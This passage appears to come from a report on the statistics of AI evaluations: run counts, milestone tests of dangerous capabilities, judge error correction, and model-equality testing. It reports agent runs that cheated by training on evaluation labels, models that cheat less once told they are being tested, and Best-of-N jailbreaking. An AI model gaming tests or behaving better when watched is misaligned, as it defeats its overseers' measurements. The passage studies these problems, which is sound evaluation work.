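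In the main study, researchers paired three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. With rule-breaking runs excluded, the highest and lowest average scores among the pairings differed by 0.0095. The median standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, so luck typically mattered more than the choice of pairing. When the researchers compared three-run averages for pairings that used the same model, the worse pairing had the higher average in 28% to 44% of the possible draws.

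With the same scaffolds, GLM-5.3, a larger version of one of the models, scored 0.0091 higher on average. That difference is seven standard errors, so it is almost certainly a real improvement on this task. But someone who ran each model once would have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time.

By the formula above, detecting the improvement from the larger model takes about 21 runs of each model. Detecting the widest gap between two scaffolds takes about 39 runs of each scaffold on the larger model and 113 on the smaller one. At list prices, ignoring caching and reasoning tokens, the scaffold comparison would cost roughly $750 on the larger model and $120 on the smaller one. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka picked these gaps after seeing the data, which makes them look larger than they probably are, so a fresh comparison could need more runs.

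A continuous score reduces the number of runs needed. Every run that followed the rules beat the original program, so a test that counted any improvement as a pass would have given all six pairings 100%. A pass mark at the median score would be much more informative, but detecting the same small difference would still take about 57% more runs than with the continuous score.

The large number of runs also revealed that ten of the 312 broke the rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores in the study. Five of the ten trained on a labelled file meant only for evaluation, and the other five computed features from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. Excluding these ten runs lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. At this rate of violations, a test with ten runs would contain none about 72% of the time. If it did contain one, a person who chose the run with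 the highest score would often choose that one.

Choosing a good program was much easier than ranking the agents. The researchers simulated making several attempts, rejecting any that broke the rules, and keeping the one that scored best on the evaluation file. Three attempts cost about $2 in total and raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as switching to the larger model. Ten attempts raised it by 0.0136. The extra attempts mainly protected against a bad run, since they raised the low end of the score distribution far more than the high end.

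More runs couldn't show how much of the gains would last on later flights, because the agents had tuned their programs on flights from 2006, the same year as the hidden test. On flights from 2007, the programs kept only about a third of their improvement, and 33 of the 446 that followed the rules did worse than the original. The differences between runs and between pairings also shrank, but runs of the same pairing still varied more than the pairings' averages did.

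The study covers one task, so 39 and 113 aren't general requirements. An evaluator with a different task can do a pilot of perhaps ten runs, estimate the standard deviation, and enter it into the formula along with the smallest gap that would change the decision.

### Testing from prepared milestones

Repeating the whole task is impractical if an agent almost never completes it. This is common in tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether an agent can set up its own servers. Evaluators can instead divide the task into milestones that the agent must pass in order, set up the environment as it should be at the start of each, and run the agent from there. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, trace this method to a 2024 paper by Phuong and colleagues on dangerous capabilities.

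Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent has a 10% chance of passing each. It completes the task in one run in 10,000, so an evaluator would need about 30,000 full runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. With 100 runs from each milestone, the evaluator should see about ten successes at each. Multiplying the four observed rates estimates the chance of full success with a relative standard error of about 64%. The evaluator would need about 24,000 full runs to match that precision, compared with 400 shorter runs here. Parulekar and Liu's estimator for rare tokens uses the same idea.

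Unlike resampling from the middle of a text, a milestone test has to restore files, accounts and web pages too.

### What forty failures can rule out

Often the agent fails every run at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this a clean sheet and ask what it shows about an agent that may retry. They reanalyse a published test in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They want to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within a given number of attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone.

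The clean record supports the 1% limit for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.

To see why, consider the highest success rates that are still compatible with the test. If the agent passes each milestone with probability p, the chance of forty failures is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls to 2.5% at p = 8.8%. (One milestone could have a higher rate, but the others would then need lower ones, and the product of all four is greatest when they are equal.)

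With a full reset, the agent needs four successes in a row, which has probability p⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. In B attempts there are B − 3 places where such a streak could start, so the chance of completing the task is at most

(B − 3) × p⁴

This stays below 1% up to B = 169. The bound is slightly too cautious, and a computer-assisted proof extends it to 185.

If progress is permanent, the agent needs only four successes in total. At the same value of p, its chance of getting them is 0.8% in 10 attempts, 1.2% in 11, and more than 99.9% in 169. The same forty failures therefore don't rule out near-certain success if the agent can save its work and make that many attempts.

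More testing helps much less in that case:

| Failed runs at each of four milestones | Attempts allowed with full reset | Attempts allowed if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of runs roughly halves p. This divides p⁴ by about 16, which allows many more attempts under a full reset but only about twice as many when the agent keeps its progress. The guarantee also requires the evaluator to fix the number of runs in advance and observe no successes at any milestone.

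Many real tasks fall between the two cases. An agent might lose its work on the first three milestones if it fails at any of them, but keep it once it has passed all three. With enough attempts, it will almost certainly pass the fourth milestone, so the risk depends mainly on the first three. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that when success is rare and the agent has many attempts, the most efficient test uses nearly all its runs on long stretches like the first three milestones, and divides those runs equally among the stretches' milestones.

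### Are the prepared states realistic?

All these limits assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than it was from the prepared state, whatever has happened earlier in the run. The milestone test doesn't check this assumption. A prepared state may contain files that somebody else wrote and organized, and an agent might do better with its own. It might also learn from earlier failures, or find a route that skips a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, which reported that milestone tests can underestimate how often agents complete the whole task.

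Multiplying the success rates at each milestone can also underestimate the chance of completing a task when the outcomes share a cause. Suppose that in 5% of deployments the agent adopts a strategy that works at every milestone, and in the rest it always fails. Tests from each prepared state would show a success rate of 5%, and multiplying the rates for four milestones gives a 1 in 160,000 chance of completing the task. The true chance is 1 in 20. If each test run draws its strategy independently, there is also a 13% chance that all forty runs fail, so seeing no successes wouldn't be surprising. Shared causes make a dangerous plan more likely to succeed at every step, even though they also make a long run less likely to contain an error.

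An evaluator can check part of the assumption by saving the states that an agent reaches in full runs, then comparing its success rate when started from those states with its rate from the prepared ones. But an agent that failed at the first milestone in all ten attempts will rarely reach any later states to save.

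## Errors that more samples do not remove

Sampling error is the difference between an estimate and the average that unlimited runs of the same test would give. That average can itself differ from the rate the evaluator wants to know, and statisticians call this second difference bias. If the bias is b and a single verdict has standard deviation σ, the mean squared error of an estimate from n independent runs is

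b² + σ²/n

A million runs make the second term tiny but leave the first unchanged.

### Mistakes by the judge

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 run in 10,000. The judge catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones. A million runs would give roughly these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless runs | 1,000 | 998,900 |

The judge classifies 99.9% of the runs correctly, but only 8% of the runs it flags are actually harmful, because harmless runs are so much more common. The evaluator would report a rate of 0.109%, eleven times the true rate, with a 95% interval from 0.103% to 0.115%. More runs would narrow this interval but would not move it closer to the true rate.

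In tests of repeated attempts, more samples increase the bias, because each attempt is another chance for a false alarm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that false alarms greatly inflate the measured success of the attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which varies a harmful request until an attempt succeeds. The study's human labellers read 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged, most of them from attacks, and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful.

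The study also tested four other judges on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. However, the first judge had wrongly labeled every harmless answer in that set as harmful, so the test was harder than ordinary use.

### Correcting for known error rates

Rogan and Gladen gave a correction for medical screening tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Let θ be the true rate and p the rate at which the judge flags runs. The judge's sensitivity q₁ is the share of bad runs it flags, and its specificity q₀ is the share of harmless runs it passes. Flags come from both kinds of run:

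p = q₁ × θ + (1 − q₀) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The numerator is the flag rate minus the false-alarm rate, and dividing by the denominator scales it up to allow for missed cases. In the example, (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1)/0.899 gives the correct rate of 0.0001.

The correction works well for common outcomes but can fail for rare ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On a calibration set, GPT-5.4 correctly labeled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If a judge with these error rates marks 30% of pairs as similar, the corrected share is 32%. If it marks 3%, the corrected share is negative, because the judge would be expected to mark about 3.2% even if no pairs were similar.

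For rare behaviours, the evaluator has to know the false-alarm rate extremely precisely. In the example, an evaluator might estimate it by having people label 1,000 harmless runs and counting how many the judge flags:

| False alarms in 1,000 harmless runs | Chance of this count | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | −0.10% |

Only a count of exactly one gives a sensible answer. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

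[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of runs the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and bad runs that people labelled to measure the judge's errors. Scoring more runs reduces only the first term. In the example, a standard error of 10% of the true rate would require about 12 million human-labelled harmless runs, even if the judge scored unlimited runs. Without the judge, people could get the same precision by labelling about a million random runs.

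Lee and colleagues calculated when a corrected judge does better than using the same number of human labels directly on test runs. If the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of run, it helps only when the true rate is between 6% and 94%. If it is right 99% of the time, the true rate has to be above about 1%. On Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people vote for the better of two answers, none of the judge models they tested was accurate enough to do better than human labels alone.

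### Using people where they help most

An evaluator looking for a rare behaviour should have people read the flagged runs, so that the judge's false alarms are not counted. In the example, they would read 1,090 of the million runs and find 90 real cases.

The number of bad runs the judge misses is harder to estimate. If people also read 3,000 random unflagged runs and find nothing, there could still be as many as about 1,000 missed cases in the million, by the rule of three. The evaluator can instead measure the judge's sensitivity on runs known to be bad, for example from a model steered towards harmful answers. But those may be easier to recognize than the bad runs an ordinary model produces.

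The direction of the error also varies between judges. In a human check of 500 answers, *SARSteer* (2025) found that its judge caught 183 of 186 unsafe answers but also flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for instance by explaining why the request was dangerous. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, found that three of its judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. One of them, Fanar, missed up to twenty for every false alarm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

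A judge's errors depend on the answers it grades, so error rates measured on one model's answers may be wrong for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was far better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones for Qwen than for Gemma.

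A method called PPI++ did better by using human labels for each model separately:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all runs − judge's average on the labelled runs)

The human average comes from a labelled subsample, and the second term adjusts it if the judge's verdicts suggest that the subsample was unusually good or bad. The method chooses λ to minimize the variance, so a useless judge gets a λ near zero and hardly affects the estimate. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8. PPI++ requires the labelled runs to be representative of the test, but Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the labelled set has a different rate of bad runs, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

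### When deployment differs from the test

Even a perfect judge can score only the runs it receives. Users may write different prompts from the testers and have longer conversations, a business may add its own system instructions and tools, and the decoding settings may differ. Each of these differences can change the rate.

Reweighting can correct for a known change in the mix of tasks. If a model misbehaves in 0.02% of chats and 1% of coding tasks, a test of 90% chats and 10% coding tasks gives an average of about 0.12%. For a deployment split equally between the two, the evaluator can reweight the same rates to get 0.51%. Reweighting fails if the test left out some kinds of use, or if the rate within a category changes because the deployment uses different tools.

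OpenAI's replay study, described in the section on deployment forecasts, measured how much such differences matter. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own users again in the test environment. The prompts and weights matched those in production, so differences from the production rates came mainly from the environment. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's answers to prompts from GPT-5.2's users. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the answers, which they have since fixed.

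### Detecting a changed distribution

A provider can also change the model it serves under the same name during or after an evaluation. An evaluator who saved samples from the original model can draw new ones and test whether both sets come from the same distribution.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a score for how similar two answers are, such as the share of positions at which their characters match. The squared MMD is

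average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

The result should be close to zero if the distributions are the same. In a simple case, the similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. If one model answers "yes" 90% of the time, another answers "yes" 60% of the time, and both otherwise answer "no", the result is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

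To test whether a gap could be due to chance, the evaluator pools the answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two new sets, and recalculates the gap. The evaluator repeats this many times and concludes that the model has changed if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a gap at least as large as the observed one.

With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of changes to the model. In 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 served a different distribution from the one Meta's released weights define.

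*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service but requires a trusted copy of the model. According to *DiFR* (2025), the evaluator typically draws 100 answers from the copy and ranks the service's answer among them using the copy's token probabilities. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so over many prompts the ranks should be spread evenly.

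These tests can miss real changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when a provider stored a small model's weights at lower precision, the MMD test detected the change less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%. The test would also report a change 5% of the time if nothing had changed. Running the same model on different software could also produce false results.

Even a reliable test of this kind measures something different from a safety test. It can respond to a change in writing style that doesn't affect the leak rate. With ten samples per prompt, it would almost certainly miss an increase in the leak rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

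### Tests that the model recognizes

A model's output probabilities depend on its context, including any signs that it is being tested. If those signs change its behavior, outputs sampled in the test come from a different distribution than outputs in real use.

For example, a model might misbehave in 1% of the runs it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 80% of tests but mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, it will misbehave in 0.28% of test runs and 0.96% of deployment runs. A larger test would estimate the 0.28% rate more precisely, but not the deployment rate.

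The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of evaluation awareness. Prompted awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use when asked, and unprompted awareness is when it mentions being tested without being asked. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each type of traditional test and 5.4% of those from real conversations. It often relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Unprompted mentions were much less common, appearing in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations.

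Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness inside the network. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 found internal signs that recognizing a test had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the report contains almost nothing about how the model's behaviour changed as a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

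The best way to measure how signs of a test affect a model's behaviour is to change only those signs. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result, which comes from a single environment, very tentative. The result may also understate the effect, because the model could have suspected a test without the extra line.

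Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of whether six models respect warnings, which compared their behaviour in a test with their behaviour in similar real coding tasks. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed what the test measured, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions and so presumably distrusted the warning. The tests and real tasks were only approximately matched, but the results suggest that evaluators can't correct for awareness by assuming that models always behave better in tests.

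### Tests drawn from real traffic

The main remedy is to build tests from real conversations, as OpenAI's replay study did. The prompts then have the same mix as real use and contain few signs of a test. On all three of Williams and colleagues' measures of test awareness, the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some online services. A model comparing a real run with a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time,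 close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the extra information, this fell to 11.6%. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that inconsistent tool responses can still reveal a simulation, and that newer models notice them more easily.

Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested WildChat as a substitute, using about 100,000 of its conversations and five OpenAI models. About 95% of the predicted misbehaviour rates were within a factor of 11 of the real ones. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents. WildChat's conversations, which are mostly short and date from 2023 and 2024, barely cover these.

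OpenAI's replays of its private ChatGPT data excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and people who hadn't allowed the company to use their data. If the study's grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies both before and after release, the forecast and the measured rate can agree closely while both are far too high.
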